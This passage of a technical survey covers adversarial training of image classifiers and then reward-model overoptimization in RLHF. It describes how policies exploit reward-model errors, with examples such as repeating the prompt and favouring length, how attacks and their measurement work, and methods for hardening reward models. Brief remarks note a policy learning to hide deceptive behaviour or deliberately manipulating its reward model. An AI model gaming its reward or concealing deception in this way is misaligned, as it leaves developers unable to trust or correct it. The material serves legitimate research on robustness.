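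In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. RobustBench lists the β = 6 network at 53.08% under AutoAttack, nine percentage points above Mądry and colleagues' network, although the β = 6 network was tested with a slightly smaller perturbation limit of 0.031.

Lowering clean accuracy doesn't always raise robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used TRADES and 50 million generated images to train a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. When they raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

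### Why robustness needs more data

Even when a classifier could be accurate on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, it may need many more examples to learn robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple problem. Two classes of points lie around opposite centres, with random noise in every feature, and the learner has to find the direction that separates them.

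Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 that flips sign between the two classes, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner can build a linear classifier from a single labelled example by using its feature values, multiplied by its label, as the weights. On new points, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

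An attacker who can change each feature by 0.3 can lower the margin by 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise, so the margin falls by about 12,200 and robust accuracy is about 20%. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in the weights halves, the attacker can lower the margin by only about 6,500, and robust accuracy rises to over 99%. The noise in the weights mostly cancels on ordinary points, but the attacker can exploit every noisy weight at once.

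Schmidt and colleagues studied a setting where one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. They proved that no learning method can avoid this difference in that setting. In a second problem, with binary features, thresholding each feature removed the need for extra data. This fits Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which learned to threshold its pixels.

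This conflict disappears with enough data, unlike the one that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. A shortage of training images is therefore a plausible reason for poor robustness, though the result doesn't establish how many images a real network needs.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found signs of such a shortage in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Developers can usually continue ordinary training long after a network fits its training images without harming its accuracy on test images. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell while robust accuracy on training images kept rising.

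They called this robust overfitting. Unlike in the sudden collapse of single-step training, the network still withstands PGD on its training images, but it has learned to resist changes to those images in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

Rice and colleagues found that no standard remedy they tried, such as stronger regularization or data augmentation, did much better on its own than keeping the weights from when robust accuracy peaked. With this early stopping, plain PGD training matched almost every improved method published by then. RobustBench lists their network at 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, almost the same as the TRADES network, although their network is wider. A good part of TRADES's apparent advantage over Mądry and colleagues' network may therefore come from when training stopped rather than from the loss.

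### Generated images

Training on more images improves robust accuracy more than early stopping does. The table lists five WideResNet-70-16 networks from RobustBench and, for each, the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced.

| Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
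| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated, newer diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

One of the 2021 networks trained on a hundred times as many generated images as the other, but its robust accuracy was only two points higher. The 2023 network used half as many images as the 2021 network with the larger set, and scored about 4.5 points higher in both columns. Its images came from a better diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Training methods also changed between rows, so not all of the improvement comes from the images.

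A generator can help even though it learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the classifier. It provides millions of new images, which make it harder for the classifier to overfit to the original set.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the length of training fixed. When trained only on real images, their transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy against 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, the figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. With only generated images, they were about the same, at 94.41% and 73.56%. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so other architectures may gain less from generated images.

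### Does the conflict apply to photographs?

Clean and robust accuracy rose together in these experiments, so the earlier networks were well short of the point where any trade-off becomes unavoidable. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) had argued similarly in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. They constructed a problem in which a single predictor is both accurate and robust. Training on unlimited data finds that predictor, but adversarial training on a small sample still lowers clean accuracy. Limited data seems to explain much of the loss on CIFAR-10 too.

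In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) instead blamed the training methods. They found that differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are at least about 0.21 apart in L-infinity distance. Changes of up to 8/255 could turn two images into the same image only if they were within about 0.063 of each other, so some function classifies all of these images correctly under every allowed change. This rules out a direct contradiction between the labels, but it's weak evidence that a model can learn such a function, which may be impossible to find from the training images alone.

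Another proposal is to change the definition of robustness. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object that the usual loss trains a network to give the same answer for every allowed alteration of an image, even where the true class probabilities change. They instead compare the network's output on an altered image with the true probabilities for that altered image, which they have to approximate.

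Their WideResNet-70-16, trained with 1 million generated images, has 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The network in the table with the same architecture and number of generated images has 88.54% and 64.20%. The new definition therefore seems to have shifted the trade-off slightly towards clean accuracy rather than removing it.

Some conflict between robustness and accuracy may remain even with plenty of data. The 2023 network is about 1.5 points less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's ordinary network, which is smaller and used no generated images.

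### Counting the computation

Each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass through the network, so an iteration of *k*-step training takes *k* + 1 forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

That slightly overstates the compute needed, because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights. A common rule of thumb counts a forward run as one unit, a backward run for the inputs as one, and the weight gradients as one more, so an ordinary iteration takes three units. Ten attack steps and a weight update take 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as much. TRADES also has to process the unaltered images, which brings the total to about 27 units, or nine times an ordinary iteration. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the same ratio for a ten-step iteration.

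*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) introduced **free adversarial training**, which uses a single backward pass to compute two gradients, one for updating the weights and one for updating the changes to the images. It repeats this *m* times on each batch, starting each round from the changes left by the last one. It trains for only 1/*m* as many epochs, so the total compute matches that of ordinary training. With *m* = 8, for example, it trains for 25 epochs instead of 200.

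The saving has two drawbacks. Each change comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update, so it is slightly out of date, and the network sees the same images many times in a row. RobustBench lists the free network at 86.11% clean and 41.47% robust accuracy, which are about 1 and 2.5 points lower, respectively, than the figures for Mądry and colleagues' network. The gap can be much wider when attacks are allowed larger perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares free training with ten-step training at four perturbation limits. Under AutoAttack, ten-step training kept 46.95%, 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48% accuracy, while free training kept 40.23% and 28.04% at the first two limits and 0% at the other two.

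Wong and colleagues reported that **fast adversarial training**, their single-step method with a random start, trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with ten hours for the free method. Part of the saving came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer passes over the data, both of which also speed up PGD training. Under AutoAttack, the network's accuracy is less than a percentage point below that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but its clean accuracy is 83.34%, nearly four points lower.

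Single-step training becomes riskier as the attacker's limit grows. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested four versions on a WideResNet-28-10 with a limit of 12/255. Plain FGSM training and the version with a random start had clean accuracy of 80.23% and 61.65%, but both fell to 0% under AutoAttack. Two newer versions kept 30.17% and 32.13% under AutoAttack. Even at 8/255, one of the newer versions had 51.31% accuracy against fifty-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. This nine-point drop is three times that of Mądry and colleagues' network, so PGD may still miss some adversarial examples because of the shape of the loss surface.

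### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take the standard method. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas for the loss, which they describe as the first scaling laws for adversarial training. One of them has the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

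where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Here β is an exponent, not the TRADES weight. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. *E* is the loss that remains with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

The quality of the generated images changes both *B* and *E*. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality with FID, which is lower when a set of images is statistically closer to real ones. Their generators had FID scores from 1.65 to 35.54. They fitted the formula using images from four generators, and it also predicted the losses for two others.

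When the training images are of high quality, extra compute improves robustness most if the network and the dataset grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much compute, the best network has about nine times as many weights and trains on about eleven times as many images. By this standard, the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, which held the previous record, was too large for its dataset. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher.

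The paper's best network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It trained on 300 million different generated images and used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the paper's formula for training compute, that is at least five times what the smaller network used, for a gain of two points.

The scaling laws predict that further gains will be slow and that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

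The estimate of 10³⁰ is much less certain than the measured results because it extends a curve to about a billion times the computation of the largest run. The curve also describes only one type of network and one training method, so a better method could follow a different curve. There is good evidence for the slow growth within the measured range, but not for the exact height of the plateau.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

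A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack succeeded against their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

The people averaged about 64% on the attacked images, and GPT-4 scored 44.12%. If the people had got all the other 7,371 images right, their average over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. From this, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For example, they show a picture of a horse that people no longer labelled "horse" after the attack.

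The estimate of a tenth is probably too high, because about three of its ten percentage points come from errors people made on the original images, which the attack didn't cause. The participants scored about 25 points better on the originals, but still mislabelled roughly one in nine. A stricter count in the same paper found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. It treated an image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network.

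Three people from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the attacked images came from a single network. Attacks on highly robust networks are more likely to fool people, so attacks on an ordinary network would probably produce fewer invalid images. Still, the study shows that changes of up to 8/255 don't always preserve the label, although the benchmark assumes they do. Excluding the 727 invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

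Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that attacks during training create invalid images, which no longer look like what their labels describe. Training on these would create a conflict with clean accuracy that more data wouldn't remove. The 0.21 gap between differently labelled images doesn't rule this out, since an altered horse can look like another animal without matching any image in the dataset.

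### Results since 2024

The CIFAR-10 record has barely changed. Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June. Bunzel noted in July that the newest model on any of the leaderboards was from 2024. The top CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench is from 2023 and has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

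Wu and colleagues report better results than either leader, though neither of their networks was on the leaderboards. Their larger transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on 50 million generated images of slightly lower quality than Bartoldson and colleagues' 300 million.

Wu and colleagues credit the transformer's architecture, though computation may also have contributed, because their reported training speeds suggest that the transformer needs more operations per image than the WideResNet-94-16. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of RobustBench's ordinary network, so a robust CIFAR-10 classifier no longer has to be less accurate than an ordinary one from a few years ago. An ordinary network with the same architecture, data and computation might well be more accurate than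 the robust transformer. The best ordinary result in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5%.

The largest recent gain was on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with about a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the previous best network. The captions replaced class labels, and a separate, frozen text network converted them into a form the image network could learn to match. RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard doesn't include this network, and the leaderboard's top entry in Bunzel's data has 62.12% robust accuracy.

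To make this feasible, Wang and colleagues trained mostly on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step PGD. In tests on a smaller network, shrinking the early images cut computation by three-quarters and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Using one attack step instead of three in the early stage halved the computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. The final run still took twelve times as much computation as the previous best network, and they estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

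More varied data helped even when the network processed the same total number of images in training. Moving from about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to a set of 13 million raised clean accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8% and accuracy against 20-step PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%. Enlarging the network helped little on the smaller set, but on the larger set it raised robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.5%.

The billion-weight network was trained only against L-infinity attacks, but it was also more robust to other kinds of changes. It kept 70.4% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2 and 46.7% against L1 changes of up to 75, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier L-infinity-trained network in the comparison.

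## How a policy exploits a reward model, and how this differs from attacking a classifier

In the image experiments, an altered picture kept its original label. A policy in training, however, writes new responses that nobody has rated, and the reward model scores them. Those scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the ones that people compared.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

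Tracking this with human raters is expensive, because every point on a curve requires many new ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

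Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses to each prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, as in ordinary RLHF. In both cases, they measured the distance from the starting policy as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 1,000 responses per prompt give a *d* of about 2.4 and 60,000 give about 3.2.

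The gold reward first rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{bon} - \beta_{bon}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{RL} - \beta_{RL} \log d)$$

Gao and colleagues shifted the gold reward scores so that the starting policy averages zero. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downward. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment up to *n* = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails near the start of training.

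The rise and fall appear only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge.

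### Delaying overoptimization and removing it

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at α/β. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| α | β | Peak at *d* | Gold reward at the peak | Back to zero at *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | no peak | keeps rising | never |

Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height, but the gold reward still falls after the peak. If an experiment stops at *d* = 8, the gold reward has dropped from 2.5 to 1.6 with β at 0.1, but with β at 0.05 it has reached 4.8 and is still rising. The second reward model may therefore appear to have removed overoptimization when it has only delayed it. Removing overoptimization requires β to be zero, and an experiment can support the claim that it is zero only over the distances the experiment covers.

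Under reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. With α at 1, again for illustration, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from *d* = 2.7 to *d* = 20.1. A modest improvement in the reward model could therefore delay the fall until a much larger *d*.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so a larger reward model helped almost entirely by delaying overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights on a summarization task. They performed about equally well at first, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster as the policy trained.

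More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, and four passes gave 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655.

Much like stopping early, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward.

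### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 above average on the proxy then scores, on average, 2 above average on the gold model, because the other 2 points come from noise. Choosing responses with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold reward, but more slowly than the proxy score.

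Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy can then lengthen its answers past the point where length helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a change of distribution, in which a reward model that predicts well on the training pairs may still misjudge the responses that an optimized policy writes.

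The fitted curves are less reliable beyond the distances tested. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a limit on how far best-of-*n* selection can overstate quality when large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Apart from a constant, the limit grows with the square root of log *n*, which is roughly proportional to *d*. The fitted gold reward eventually falls in proportion to *d*², which is faster than this limit allows. So if large errors are that rare, the best-of-*n* curve must flatten beyond the measured range.

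### A min-max objective for reward models

The classifier objective from adversarial training has a direct counterpart for reward models:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi_{SFT}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(s\,(R_\theta(x,y) - R_\theta(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

The attacker is a policy π from an allowed set Π. It generates a response *y* to the prompt *x*, and the starting policy generates another response, *y′*. The sign *s* is +1 if *y* has the higher gold reward and −1 if *y′* does. The inner maximization searches for a policy whose responses the reward model ranks wrongly, and the outer minimization trains the reward model to rank them correctly.

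If the reward model gives *y* a score of 3 and *y′* a score of 1, the loss is 0.13 when *y* really is better and 2.13 when *y* is worse. An attacker must therefore know which response is better to compute the loss.

A policy in ordinary RLHF maximizes the reward rather than the reward model's error. It therefore has no incentive to find good responses that the reward model underrates, although they count as errors in the formula.

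Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on how much each pixel in an image can change, because the size of an edit to text doesn't determine its effect on quality. Deleting "not" from medical advice can reverse its meaning, and rewording every sentence may leave its quality unchanged.

Limiting the KL divergence restricts how far the policy moves from the starting policy, but it restricts moves toward good and bad responses equally. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain evasive answer once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always gives this answer has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, on that prompt, and the divergence would be the same if the answer were equally rare but excellent. The divergence is also averaged over prompts. An average of 0.1 would allow a divergence of 10 on one prompt in 100, which is enough for the policy to always give a response that the starting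 policy gave once in 22,000 attempts.

Reward models have no set of changes known to preserve the label, so new responses need new judgements. Gao and colleagues could get these instantly from their gold model, but human judgements are slower and cost more. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) avoid collecting new judgements by using the rule that damaging a response should not raise its score. For example, a good answer should score at least as high as the same answer with an unrelated sentence inserted.

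This rule gives developers a known ranking again, but only for the kinds of damage they think to test. The rule can also be wrong. Tamber and colleagues note that many of the replacement words a language model suggests may make sense in context, so a small rise in score isn't always an error.

PGD can change a pixel by 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, but no valid text lies halfway between two words. An attack on text can use gradients to guess which replacement word will raise the score, but it then has to try the replacement to find out. Tamber and colleagues' main search tries 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, for a total of up to about 131,000 versions of a response.

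Reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's score for each response, not its gradients. Masking the gradients, which made many image defenses look robust, would therefore not protect a reward model from a policy.

PGD attacks each image from scratch, while a policy exploiting a reward model applies what it learns on one prompt to others. Training therefore favours tricks that work on many prompts, and the policy can rewrite a whole response to use them. One reward model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt.

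Finding a strong attacker against a reward model can take a full reinforcement-learning run, whereas PGD on CIFAR-10 took seven gradient steps. Mądry and colleagues could compute new attacks for every weight update, but repeating a reinforcement-learning run that often would be impractical. A developer can realistically run only a few rounds of attack and retraining, so the reward model learns from far fewer attackers.

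Someone attacking a deployed classifier chooses the input, so one adversarial example is enough to cause harm. In RLHF, the harm depends on what the policy writes after training. If the reward model misjudges a response that the policy never tries during training, the error has no effect on the policy. Some developers also use reward models to filter or select responses after deployment, where a single error can cause harm directly, much as with a classifier.

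### Whether a reward model must be robust

One view is that the reward model doesn't need to be robust, because users only interact with the policy. The reward model is there to extend a limited number of human judgements to many more responses. It can have any number of adversarial examples as long as it steers the policy towards good responses until training stops. Developers can also collect judgements of the policy's latest responses and update the reward model before its errors do much damage.

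Gao and colleagues estimated that, with such updates, dividing a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up across rounds, neither of which they tested.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give theoretical support for the view that some reward model errors don't matter. They studied simplified policies trained with exact gradients on one prompt. They showed that if the reward model is wrong only about responses that the starting policy almost never produces, training for a fixed time leads to nearly the same policy as training on the true reward.

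Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 but is rare, while a more common response has a reward of 0.8. Training on the true reward can first make the 0.8 response dominant and then stall there for a long time. Training on a reward model that wrongly gives this response a very low score avoids the delay.

Bukharin and colleagues' results also suggest that a policy can miss many of a reward model's errors. They trained a policy for three times as many steps as it needed to reach its best performance, and it produced clear failures on only 1.34% of test prompts. An attacker trained specifically to find errors succeeded on every prompt when given four attempts at each.

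Critics reply that a stronger optimizer will find the errors that a weaker one missed. The theorem from Shang and colleagues is consistent with this, because it requires misjudged responses to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. If a run of a certain length requires them to be 1,000 times rarer than some baseline, a run twice as long requires them to be a million times rarer. Teaching a policy abilities that go beyond its human examples may require long training, and collecting enough new judgements along the way could be too expensive. Another worry is that a policy rewarded for deceptive behaviour, even briefly, may later learn to hide it instead of giving it up.

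Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

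Worst-case robustness seems to be more than RLHF needs, as the first view holds, because the reward model only has to be accurate enough on the responses the policy tries. But those responses depend partly on the reward model's errors, so developers can't fully specify them in advance, and the policy is likely to try more of them the longer it trains.

### Measures of robustness and how they mislead

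A reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs is the easiest test to run, but it is a poor guide to how well a policy trained against that model will do. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy designed to ignore harmless errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind and reports that scores on it strongly predict best-of-*n* performance. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

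**Attack success** is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the reward model rank responses wrongly. This share depends on how a failure is defined. Bukharin and colleagues' standard criterion counts a disagreement with the gold ranking, which can happen by chance when two responses are similar. Their strict criterion requires that a response score above the starting policy's average on the reward model and that its gold reward be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. An attack that replaced words with synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the standard criterion and on none under the strict one.

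As with image classifiers, a weak search makes attack success look too low. Tamber and colleagues trained a search engine's scoring model to resist small edits such as swapped letters and deleted words. An attack that searched for up to 128 steps succeeded 9.28% of the time. With up to 512 steps and more candidates per step, it succeeded 78.01% of the time.

Tamber and colleagues measure **steps to success**, the number of edits needed before a rejected response outscores the preferred one. This measure can still distinguish reward models when nearly every attack eventually works. They record a failed attack as 512 edits, so the average depends partly on where they stop the search.

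This measure can also conflict with results from policy training. Attacks on three reward models from one family, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion weights, needed an average of 198, 347 and 215 small edits respectively. The middle-sized model was therefore the hardest to attack, whereas Gao and colleagues found that reward models improved steadily with size. Editing a rejected response and training a policy evidently exploit different errors.

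Developers can instead count the training steps before a policy's true quality falls. Bukharin and colleagues call this the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness. But the count also depends on the learning rate and on how much the scores vary. A reward model that scores almost every response the same gives the policy little to learn from, so it may delay reward hacking without scoring responses more accurately. Plotting quality against KL divergence partly avoids this problem, but only when comparing runs that use the same optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization.

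**Gold reward during training** measures the policy's responses directly, but the gold model also makes errors. If the gold model shares a weakness with the reward model under test, a policy can exploit both without any visible fall in quality. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the gold model are indistinguishable from an error shared by all the reward models in a comparison, so the whole group can seem less reliable than it is.

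*CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with learned rewards, warns that neither a reward model's overall accuracy nor the policy's success rate shows whether the robot has learned to act on the wrong object. It recommends testing reward models on cases where the robot acts on the wrong object and monitoring outcomes independently of the reward.

**Judge preference** comes from people or language models comparing two responses. Judges can disagree widely about the same attack. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a reward model with 70 billion weights, human judges put the success rate at 83%, DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and Llama 405B at 24%. The people rated 50 examples and the models 128, a difference too small to explain the gap between 83% and 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges.

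How responses are compared also affects the result. Language models used as judges can favour whichever response comes first, so Bukharin and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same. This reduces the effect of order, but an attack doesn't count as successful if the judge's answer changes with the order. Preferences are also relative, so a policy can beat a rival and still be worse than it was before training. Tamber and colleagues therefore compared their trained policies with the starting model as well as with each other.

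## Training reward models on perturbed and mismatched responses

A developer can make adversarial data for a reward model by altering responses that people have already compared. Tamber and colleagues based several training methods on their rule that damaging a response should not raise its score. Their work is probably the closest counterpart to adversarial training of image classifiers.

### Altered responses and their losses

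Their reward models keep the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each response *y* in a batch, the program also makes one small alteration to get a damaged version *ỹ*, and adds the penalty

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; R(x,\tilde{y}) - R(x,y)\big)^2$$

where *w* sets its weight. If the original scores 1.0 and the damaged version 1.5, the penalty is 0.25*w*. If the damaged version scores 0.6, there is no penalty. This is called a hinge penalty, and it doesn't specify how far the score should fall, which is sensible because a typo does less damage than a nonsense sentence. It applies to rejected responses as well as preferred ones.

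Tamber and colleagues used it with three kinds of alteration:

- String edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap whole words.
- Token swaps replace a token (a word or part of a word) with one that should raise the score.
- Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence, taken from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages.

The token swaps use HotFlip. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. If *g* is the gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding *e*, swapping in a token with embedding *e′* should change the score by about *g* · (*e′* − *e*). One gradient is therefore enough to rank every possible replacement. The estimate assumes the score is linear between the two embeddings, so it can be wrong.

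A fourth method alters the embeddings directly. It adds a small random change to the embeddings of the prompt and the response, takes one gradient step that raises the Bradley-Terry loss, and projects the result back to within an L2 distance ε of the originals. Training then minimizes the sum of the losses on the original and altered embeddings. The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any text.

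Tamber and colleagues call their method PGD, but it takes a single step from a random start, while Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10. It is closer to Wong and colleagues' fast adversarial training. Single-step training sometimes produced image classifiers that withstood only the single-step attack. Tamber and colleagues tested their reward models with altered text, not with a multi-step attack on the embeddings, so their results don't show whether the reward models have the same weakness.

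The combined method uses all four. It perturbs every embedding, and to save computation it picks one of the three text alterations at random for each response. Training a reward model with 3 billion weights this way took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs.

### How far the protection carries over

Tamber and colleagues tested the models on 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one preferred and three rejected responses that every model ranked correctly. Three of the attacks edited a rejected response to make it outscore the preferred one. The first used string edits and the second used HotFlip swaps, as in training. The third, which none of the training methods used, replaced words with ones that fit the context, suggested by a masked language model (a model that fills in missing words). A fourth attack inserted a sentence into the preferred response and succeeded if the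 score rose.

The table gives the attacks' success rates against the 3-billion-weight reward models. Accuracy is the average on two preference benchmarks with no attack.

| Training | String edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| String edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
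| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

The combined method protects best against string edits and HotFlip swaps, but it trained on both. The masked-model swaps are a better test against unfamiliar attacks, and their success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, though they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Embedding perturbation, the method most like adversarial training for images, helped less in every column than training on the matching text alteration.

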